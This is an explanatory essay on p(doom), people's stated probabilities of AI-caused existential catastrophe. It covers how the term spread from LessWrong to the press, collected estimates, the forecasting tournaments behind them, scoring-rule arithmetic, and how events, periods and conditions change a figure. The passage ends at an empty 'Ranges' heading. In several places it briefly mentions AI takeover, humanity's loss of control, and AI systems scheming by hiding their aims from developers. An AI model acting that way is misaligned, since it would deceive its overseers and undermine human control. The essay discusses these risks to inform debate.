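# Sharing p(doom) and other AI risk probabilities with the public

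## What p(doom) is and how it reached the public

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a lasting loss of control to AI. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of event A. Someone who "has a p(doom) of 20%" thinks there is a one-in-five chance of such a catastrophe. For more than a decade, the term was used mainly by AI researchers and readers of a few internet forums. Since 2023, journalists have asked company heads, regulators and Nobel laureates for their p(doom). The term returned to the headlines in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported.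 Hubinger leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that studies how to keep AI systems under human control.

### The vocabulary

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that expresses how strongly a person believes something, whether or not it rests on measured frequencies. A weather service can check its forecasts against frequencies. If rain fell on about three in ten of the days for which it announced a 30% chance, those forecasts were well calibrated. Now suppose a friend opens their first restaurant, and someone offers a ticket that pays $100 if the place closes within a year. A person who would pay at most $20 for the ticket thinks closure is about 20% likely. The friend has no earlier restaurants to count, but the 20% still has meaning because it guides how much the person will pay.

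P(doom) expresses a person's degree of belief, though nobody could collect on a bet that doom will happen. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that a speaker who gives 20% does not mean that doom has happened in 20% of some reference class of past cases. It also clarifies that the figure is the chance that a catastrophe happens, not the chance that one is inevitable, as the word "doom" might suggest.

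People state p(doom) in several forms. One is a point estimate, a single figure such as 10%, which can look firmer than the person giving it thinks it is. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace telling an audience that the morning's calculation had come to 19%, but that they shouldn't listen to it very much because it might change the next day.

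*'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) gives the p(doom) of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a range of 10–25%. A range may show how unsure a speaker is on a given day or how much their view changes over time. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in late 2023, used a range in the second way when he described himself as oscillating between two figures.

A conditional claim gives a probability that holds only if something else happens, such as "50% if superintelligence is built". Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. Marcus writes this as p(doom | superintelligence), where the bar means "given". Converting it to a plain p(doom) also requires the probability that superintelligence is built. If the same speaker thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone builds it this century, the risk from superintelligence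 is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, to which the speaker must add any risk from less capable AI. The same beliefs can therefore reach the public as "50%" or "about 20%", depending on whether the condition is reported with the figure.

Finally, a probability depends on its time horizon, the period it covers, such as "within ten years" or "by 2100". If the risk were 10% in every decade, the chance of getting through ten decades would be 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%, so the risk over the century would be about 65%. Conversely, a 10% risk over a century, spread evenly, is only about 1% per decade. Real risk need not be this even, and many people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of very capable systems. Still, without a stated period, "10%" could mean a 10% risk per decade or a 10% risk over the whole century.

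### From a forum comment to a book

The earliest traced use of "p(doom)" seems to be a comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on May 25, 2009. He posted it under "This Failing Earth" on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss reasoning and the future of AI. Marcus, writing fourteen years later, could not work out where the term came from. Members of the forum commonly put percentages on their beliefs. In a question-and-answer session that LessWrong published in 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the risk at about 5% to 50%.

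The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord brought this way of thinking to general readers in *The Precipice*, published in March 2020. Ord estimated a 1-in-6 chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century. He put the chance from unaligned AI, meaning advanced AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, at 1 in 10, higher than that from all other causes combined. By his definition, a disaster that killed most people alive would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually recovered.

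Ord stated the cause, the event and the period that his estimate covered. Many later estimates lack at least one of these.

### The year the press found it

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its capabilities made talk of much stronger successors sound less remote. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn of AI's dangers. By the summer, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, was voicing similar fears. The new systems were built on Hinton and Bengio's research, which made the two harder to dismiss than the forum's percentages, which outsiders could dismiss as a hobby. Reporters began to ask what the probability was.

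People in the AI industry still used the term p(doom) half-jokingly. Marcus describes a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where the icebreaker was to "say your name and give p(doom)". Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student writing a dissertation on how to estimate p(doom) properly, told Marcus that the field used the term as tongue-in-cheek shorthand for more careful ideas. Marcus took the underlying question seriously but thought extinction was the wrong focus. Marcus proposed also estimating p(catastrophe), the probability of an incident that kills perhaps 1% or more of the population, and considered such an incident much more likely than extinction.

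The Australian broadcaster ABC News published the first big explainer on p(doom) in mid-July 2023. Its headline called the term "a dark in-joke" that could also be "one of the most important questions facing humanity". The piece included Bengio's own estimate of around 20%.

By December the emphasis had moved to measurement, and on December 6 The New York Times published Kevin Roose's article "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". According to a summary by the media site Valuetainment, p(doom) had gone from an inside joke among AI researchers to common talk in the technology industry, with optimists near zero and the gloomiest at 90%. Roose was wary of the metric. He suggested that readers could "think of p(Doom) as a kind of Rorschach test", because it is supposedly about AI but reveals more about how people feel about other people and their ability to keep a powerful technology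 in check.

That caution was missing from much of the coverage that followed. Fast Company published an explainer the next day. Best of AI's digest of it, *P(doom) is AI’s latest apocalypse metric. Here’s how to calculate your score* (2023), describes a scale from zero to 100, on which a higher score shows a stronger belief in AI's potential to eliminate humankind, so the score describes the person who holds it. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023), from the same day, went further by listing the term as new slang, next to "rizz", and explaining that a high number makes you a "doomer".

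The Business Insider writer then offered a personal p(doom) of "maybe 0.05", just after telling readers that the score is out of 100. On that scale, 0.05 is one chance in 2,000, but as an ordinary probability between 0 and 1 it is one chance in 20. It is unclear from the article which the writer meant. The same article put the AI researcher Paul Christiano's p(doom) at 10–20%, while a headline in The Independent that May had put it at 50%. Christiano had given separate figures for separate outcomes.

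The 2023 coverage treated p(doom) as a joke, a metric or a warning, and most articles did two of these at once. The readership changed over the year as the number reached people who had never seen the forum. These readers didn't have the forum's habits, such as asking "doom by when?" or expecting the speaker to revise the number the next week.

### A standard question for executives

The question soon became routine. In *The doom scale*, an opinion piece for the Israeli business outlet Calcalist, Nicole Levin recalls hearing "So what's your p-doom?" as a casual conversation opener at San Francisco house parties. Journalists and podcast hosts also asked people who had much more to lose by their answers. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put her p(doom) at about 15%. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, said 0 and argued that premature regulation was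 the bigger threat. Shear had given a figure as high as 50%. According to Valuetainment, he then played down the concern at OpenAI, where staff feared that a "doomer" in charge would hold back progress.

Amodei's public estimates have changed over time. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported Amodei's guess that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. A range of 10–25%, which Wright quotes, also circulated. On September 17, 2025, at an Axios conference in Washington, the company's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei replied, "I really hate that term", but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

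Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei's own words were looser, since a future can go very badly without extinction. His 25/75 split also leaves no room for a mediocre future, which suggests a rough division of hopes and fears more than a calculated estimate. The 25% figure was also at the top of the earlier range. Amodei may have grown more worried between "10% or 20%" in 2023 and "25%" in 2025, but the two remarks can't establish that, because he described the event differently each time.

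Other executives declined to give a percentage. Sundar Pichai of Google told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic about the outcome. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (in 2024) and Sam Altman of OpenAI (in 2025) said only that the probability is above zero.

### Lists of names and numbers

Once enough well-known people had given a p(doom), others began to collect the figures. The best-known collection is the *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. It ranks scientists, executives and forecasters by their figures and places familiar dangers among them for scale: one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumps, and the yearly risk of a shark attack. It ends with an appeal to join the campaign. In 2023 PauseAI was also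 building an online calculator that let visitors set sliders to their best guesses and get a personal p(doom), which Marcus described as "suitable for discussing at Silicon Valley cocktail parties".

The table gives six figures from the public record, lowest first. Two of them come from *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

| Person | Figure | Date | Event and period | Where it appeared |
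|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI scientist, formerly at Meta | below 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity; no period | Press reports |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 10% | March 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century | *The Precipice* |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI scientist | 10–20% | August 2026 | Human extinction, in Axios' wording; no period | CNN, quoted by Scribner |
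| Yoshua Bengio, AI scientist | about 20% | July 2023 | That AI turns out "catastrophic" | ABC News |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly"; no period | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | Reported September 2026 | "Doom"; no period in the report | Scribner |

The highest figure in the table is about ten thousand times the lowest. Some of that gap is real disagreement, since LeCun and Yampolskiy would not agree however carefully someone worded the question. But the entries do not all refer to the same event, so the table can't serve as a poll or a ranking. Scribner notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. PauseAI's definition is wider still. It includes a new AI-made biological weapon killing a large part of the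 population, an outcome Ord would exclude if the survivors recovered. PauseAI warns that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon.

The extreme entries need particular care. LeCun's "below 0.01%" accompanies a claim that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. In the more recent remark that Scribner quotes, LeCun calls any estimate a wild guess and gives no number, saying only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Yampolskiy's figure has varied between 99.9% and 99.999999%. Those differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but humanity's chance of avoiding doom falls from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million.

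Lists also go out of date as people change their minds. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised his estimate from about 20% to above 80% in roughly two years. The lists also don't represent the field, because they include people who are prominent and were willing to answer. When Grace's research group, AI Impacts, surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about the probability of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years, the median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%. A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up, and readers can easily mistake the views of such a minority for the typical view when they see them in a list of famous names.

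Anyone discussing p(doom) in public can decline to give a number, as Pichai did, or give either a point estimate, like Amodei's 25%, or a range, like Hinton's 10–20%. The speaker can also attach a condition. Christiano did so in September 2026, without giving a figure, when he wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", the likely result is a permanent loss of control.

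## Whether to state a number at all

There is a serious argument for Pichai's choice to call the risk high without giving a percentage. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on anyone's p(doom). They object to using AI risk forecasts to justify public policy, especially costly policy such as restrictions on releasing AI models openly, but not to academic forecasting or to companies using forecasts privately. A government that limits what people may do owes them an explanation, and a bare percentage doesn't provide one. It can still carry authority, though. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific without any data behind it.

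### What could back up the number

Most risk estimates rest on past cases. An insurer works out a driver's accident risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Nobody can say exactly which drivers count as similar, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

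A good theory can help people estimate the probability of an event with no recorded cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how governments respond, and no comparable model exists for either.

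The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a subjective probability must still be based on cases or a theory, and that calling it subjective only lets the forecaster avoid presenting them.

Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. The participants exchanged arguments for months and could earn money by persuading one another. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

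According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for confirmation of what they already believed because they would not be proved wrong any time soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written rationales and found speculation instead of the models they had hoped for. In one scenario, an AI cooled the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally killed everyone.

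How a question is asked can affect the answer even more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median for extinction from AI was 2% when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up, they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and filled in the X in "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes this to anchoring, the pull of whatever numbers a person has just seen or is used to. An institute employee expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had well-thought-out views. The result is still a good reason to discount a figure that someone produces on the spot.

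### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't make up for the lack of a model, because it can't reveal the error that matters most here, overestimating very unlikely events. They illustrate this with two standard ways of scoring forecasts.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 1% forecast scores 0.0001 if the event doesn't happen and about 0.98 if it does. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher scores are better. A 1% forecast scores −0.01 if the event doesn't happen and −4.6 if it does. A 0% forecast scores minus infinity if the event happens.

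Suppose that forecasters F and G answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need on the order of 100 million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G. They conclude that nobody could detect G's bias in practice.

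Those figures assume that F and G answer different questions. Much of the gap between their scores is then luck, because one of them will have had easier questions. If ε is G's floor (here 0.01), F's average lead per question is of order ε² with the log score, while the variance of each forecaster's scores is about 0.1. Averaging out the noise therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts. With the Brier score, the lead is of order ε³, and the number of forecasts needed rises to the order of 1/ε⁶.

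Tournaments, however, usually put the same questions to everyone, and most of the noise then cancels. F and G get identical scores whenever the true probability p is at least ε. Below that, F's expected lead with the log score is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≈ p ln(p/ε) + ε − p.

Averaged over all questions, F's lead is ε²/4 per question. The variance is also about ε²/4. Nearly all of it comes from the few unlikely events that do happen, for which F loses more than G. After N questions, F's total lead averages Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of √N × ε/2. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average total lead reaches 1.645 standard deviations, which gives N ≈ 10.8/ε². For the Brier score, the average lead per question is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, so N ≈ 8.1/ε².

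| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | about 100,000,000 | about 108,000 |
| Brier score | about 1,000,000,000,000 | about 81,000 |

About 100,000 questions are enough to tell G from F. Of 108,000 questions, about 1,080 have a true probability below 1%, and about five of those events will happen. G's forecasts imply about eleven, which is just far enough from five to reveal the difference. The other 107,000 questions don't help tell G from F, so a test made up only of very unlikely events would need about 1,100 questions.

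So G's bias is detectable, but detecting it would take many questions, and the 2022 tournament had only 172 of all kinds. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, however, because no one would be left to do it if extinction happened, and humanity's survival to 2100 would barely help to decide between 0.38% and 3%. A forecaster could show on other questions that they don't inflate small probabilities in general, but whether that skill carries over to AI is the reference class problem again.

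### What a number adds

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends giving numerical probabilities to one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). Suppose a team of experts studies whether people can land on Mars by 2050 and reports that it is "unlikely". A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, and "unlikely" covers both. Adding "very" and "extremely" creates a scale that is cruder than percentages and whose steps nobody has agreed on.

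Verbal estimates of probability can mean different things even to the people who agree on them. In 1951, Sherman Kent, who oversaw intelligence estimates at the CIA, had his office report that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65–35 in favor, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

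People often object that giving a number implies more knowledge than the speaker has. Alexander replies that a probability doesn't measure knowledge. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much thought went into an estimate can ask. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested the worry about false precision on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. Accuracy consistently fell when they rounded the numbers into categories as coarse as common verbal expressions, including the terms recommended to US intelligence analysts.

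These results support the claim that "a real risk" fails to distinguish a 1% chance from a 30% chance, which is the more important point for public statements. They don't support the stronger claim that 23% is a better p(doom) than 20%, because they come from questions with known answers, where forecasters could learn from their mistakes.

Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that much of a forecast's value lies in how it changes over time. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their forecast had risen to 45% by January 28 and 70% by February 11, before Russia invaded on February 24. Over the same period, headlines contradicted one another and President Biden spoke of a "distinct possibility".

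Hickman also imagined a skeptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack on the power grid, an event the skeptic thinks 1% likely. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's starting figure. Hickman didn't intend the error, but it supports stating numbers, because nobody would have spotted it if the skeptic had only spoken of being "somewhat more worried".

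A rough number can also show where two people disagree, which is useful mainly because someone then asks why. Liron Shapira, who asks guests on the show *Doom Debates* for their p(doom), grants that debating whether it is 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that the figure lies between 10% and 90%, and some put it near 0.1%. Shapira found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark had answered above 90% and Ball below 0.1%. *In partial defence of p(doom)* similarly argues that someone at an AI company who answers "less than 1%" may need to hear the arguments for worrying, whereas someone who answers "80%" can go straight to discussing what they should do about it.

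### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that probabilities of unique events make sense in principle, but they object that the existing estimates of AI risk are too poor to base policy on. So the dispute is mostly about what to do when the estimates are poor.

A reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They address part of this objection in a footnote, arguing that because advocates of restrictive policies cite high probabilities, the burden of proof falls on those advocates, who must answer the charge that their estimates are too high. If people ever use low estimates to justify restricting freedom, the footnote adds, those will need the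 same scrutiny.

That rule is defensible for a liberal state, but it only settles who must make the argument. It doesn't reduce the risk, and a government that does nothing is also relying on a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to stating a probability themselves. When Lina Khan called a p(doom) of 15% techno-optimistic, they objected that it was about a thousand times too high for that label, which implies a limit for techno-optimists near 0.015%.

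Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the size of the number matters when someone uses it to calculate expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of killing everyone is an expected loss of 80 million lives, while a 0.01% risk is an expected loss of 800,000. An error of less than one percentage point could make stopping AI development seem obligatory, so they want policies that help across the whole range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. Their commenter reasonably asked that the policies also work if the risk is high.

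### Superforecasters' record on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if any of the tournament's forecasts deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because earlier research had found that trained generalists predict better than subject experts. Later evidence makes this advice hard to follow for AI.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with results on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate,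 and both overestimated progress in green technology.

The same thing happened over the next 18 months. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions from that period and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem.

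It does not follow that 0.38% is also too low, because predicting how fast AI improves is a different task from predicting whether it will kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Still, anyone whose p(doom) was low because they expected slow progress has lost that reason, and others can no longer cite 0.38% as the view of the people who are best at predicting AI.

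The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht argues in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (2026) that predicting well doesn't prove that someone understands the world. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), he discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 with an ending in which AI exterminates humanity. He calls such scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on the plans of companies that have vast sums to carry them out. This fits Todd's finding that company leaders came closest. But Recht's argument explains the technical milestones in these scenarios better than the extinction at the end, which isn't in any company's published plans.

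### Forecasting smaller disasters

One response is to forecast things that people can check. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard described in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Four leading AI models estimate the chances of various harms, and the dashboard shows the median. At launch, the median estimate for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts had given 2% on a similar question a few months earlier.

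AIRO also covers much smaller harms, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees an advantage in including these, because people can observe smaller losses and may learn from them about larger ones. If the models give each of several hundred such events a 1% chance and none happens, their forecasts are probably too high.

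This is doubtful evidence about extinction. titotal did the same with terrorism, where researchers have death tolls for more than 13,000 attacks and the data follow a clear curve. Extending the curve to a death toll equal to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack within 50 years. titotal advises against taking that figure seriously, because the trend holds over three orders of magnitude and the calculation extends it over seven more. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and today's AI incidents involve systems much weaker than the ones people fear.

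AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of questions. Estimates that people have already published may also influence the models' own, because, according to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers.

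### Saying it without a number

Harford doubts that trading p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation. People make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation, and even an accurate forecast can leave out what matters. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. The company would have been unprepared for laptops and game consoles even if its forecast had been perfect.

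A number also makes its author an easy target. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) mocks this estimate by pointing out that it is higher than a prediction market's odds of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. If Alexander had written only that extinction was "a serious possibility", Pinker could not have made the comparison. Being open to such comparisons helps a speaker who wants others to test the claim, but hurts one who mainly wants to avoid ridicule.

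The best-known warning without a number dates from May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis could sign it without agreeing on a probability, a date or a mechanism, and all of them did. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement but praise its bluntness. They think that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, so the experts might as well state the fear directly. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also gives readers some sense of scale. But readers can't tell whether a signatory expects extinction or puts the risk at 1% and considers that high enough to make it a global priority.

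## Choosing between a single figure, a range and a conditional claim

A number removes vagueness only if listeners know what it is a probability of. Whether speakers give a single figure, a range or a conditional claim, they first have to decide which event they mean, what period the estimate covers and what they are assuming about the future.

### Event, period and condition

A LessWrong user imagined a conversation in which Alice gives a p(doom) of 90% and Bob gives 5%. Alice means that humanity will probably lose control to AI, though she isn't especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Bob means only extinction. He thinks loss of control is 95% likely but considers it an acceptable tradeoff. Alice wrongly concludes from his 5% that he thinks humanity will almost certainly stay in control. Neither can tell from the two figures that they agree about what will happen and disagree about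 whether it would be acceptable.

Headlines about Paul Christiano conflicted in 2023 because he had given two figures for different outcomes. In a podcast interview that April, he spoke of a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after human-level AI, and of a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, put the lower figure in the headline, while TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put 50% in its headline. Both articles quoted both figures further down.

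On April 27, six days before Bove's article, Christiano published a breakdown of his numbers because people were misreading the ones he had given on a podcast. In it, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Later AI systems, built by AI, take over | 7% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
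| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, within ten years of powerful AI | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano's 46% is the sum of 22% for any takeover, 9% for mass death without one and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. It is the figure closest to the "50%" in the headlines. But outcomes in which most humans die account for only 20 of those 46 percentage points, so more than half of the "doom" total is for outcomes in which most people survive.

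The breakdown also shows that the definition of the event needs to specify which deaths count as caused by AI. Christiano wouldn't describe the deaths covered by the 9% as "from AI", because AI would only have sped up the changes that led to them, but another speaker might well count them.

The period a figure covers can matter just as much. The podcaster Lex Fridman has given 10%, apparently for the chance that AI ever kills everyone. Hubinger's "above 10%" covers a single decade. Christiano's ten-year period starts when powerful AI arrives, so it has no fixed calendar dates.

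Compatible estimates can look contradictory when they rest on different conditions. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for essays on AI risk, used 15%. Carlsmith's figure allowed for the possibility that nobody would build the necessary AI by 2070, while the Fund assumed that somebody would and also counted catastrophes after 2070.

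### Conditional claims

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that people build superintelligence within ten years. If they do, the analyst thinks it has a 25% chance of causing human extinction under present policy and a 5% chance under a strict policy. The analyst thinks a strict policy is 30% likely. For simplicity, assume that policy doesn't affect whether superintelligence arrives and that weaker AI can't cause extinction.

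Given superintelligence, the chance of extinction is 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 5% = 19%. Multiplying by the 60% chance of superintelligence gives about 11%. The analyst can therefore truthfully give a figure of 5%, 11%, 19% or 25%, depending on the conditions stated with it.

| What the analyst is giving the probability of | Figure |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligence within ten years and it causes extinction | 11% |
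| It causes extinction, if people build it within ten years | 19% |
| It causes extinction, if people build it within ten years under present policy | 25% |
| It causes extinction, if people build it within ten years under a strict policy | 5% |

A journalist could quote this analyst accurately and still make them seem either fairly calm or very alarmed. For a legislator deciding whether to vote for the strict policy, the 25% and the 5% are much more useful than the 11%, which already includes the analyst's guess about how legislators will vote. If legislators found 11% reassuring and rejected the strict policy, the figure would rise to 0.6 × 25% = 15%.

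Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to p(doom) partly because he wants people to state the chance of doom conditional on what humanity does. Lists of p(doom) estimates usually put his above 95%, but in a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he compares the number's social role to that of an astrological sign. He adds that people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how AI works, and that most people lack the calibration training needed to give a meaningful figure.

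Instead of asking people for a probability, Yudkowsky would rather ask for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. The answers could reveal disagreement between two people who both say 20%, since one might want a worldwide ban and the other a testing requirement for AI companies.

Commenters on the post found his question hard to answer too. One wanted to know whose policy it meant, since a United Nations treaty and a rule for US companies are very different. Another asked how much risk could remain before a policy no longer counted as preventing extinction. A third imagined asking people in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for 50 years. These are fair complaints. Someone who would accept a remaining risk of 10% may name a milder policy than someone who insists on 0.1%, even if they agree about everything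 else, so the question works better if it states how much remaining risk is acceptable.

Another commenter replied that people who work on preventing an AI takeover need rough estimates of its probability in different circumstances. For example, they need to consider how likely a takeover is if AI systems scheme (hide their real aims from their developers) and if they don't. The probability also depends on whether the leading company is responsible and has a three-year lead over its rivals. These estimates are conditional too, so the reply is closer to Yudkowsky's view than it sounds. The remaining dispute is whether anyone should combine such estimates into an overall figure.

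Conditional estimates can separate a technical disagreement from a political one. In the discussion of Christiano's breakdown, a commenter put the risk of disaster at 95% or more if efforts to govern AI prove inadequate. Christiano put the risk of takeover by human-built AI at about 50% if nobody tries to avoid it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expects. He took the gap between 50% and 95% as a sign that they disagreed about how hard the technical problem is.

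Their conditions weren't quite the same, though. Christiano said he wasn't sure what "no effort" meant, since it is hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation. The commenter's condition was that whatever people try turns out to be insufficient, which comes close to assuming the disaster. Anyone who gives a conditional probability should make sure an outsider could tell whether the condition had been met.

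The main drawback of a conditional claim is that people easily drop the condition when they repeat it. Even the speaker may leave it out. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a figure of about 50%. In a post on X, he gave it as the risk if people create superintelligence, but *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) describes it as the chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems", without that condition. The two versions agree only if superintelligence is almost certain to be created.

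Irving also writes that he isn't claiming the 50% is precise, and that it reflects how many basic debates about AI remain unresolved. That caveat is likely to get lost too.

### Ranges

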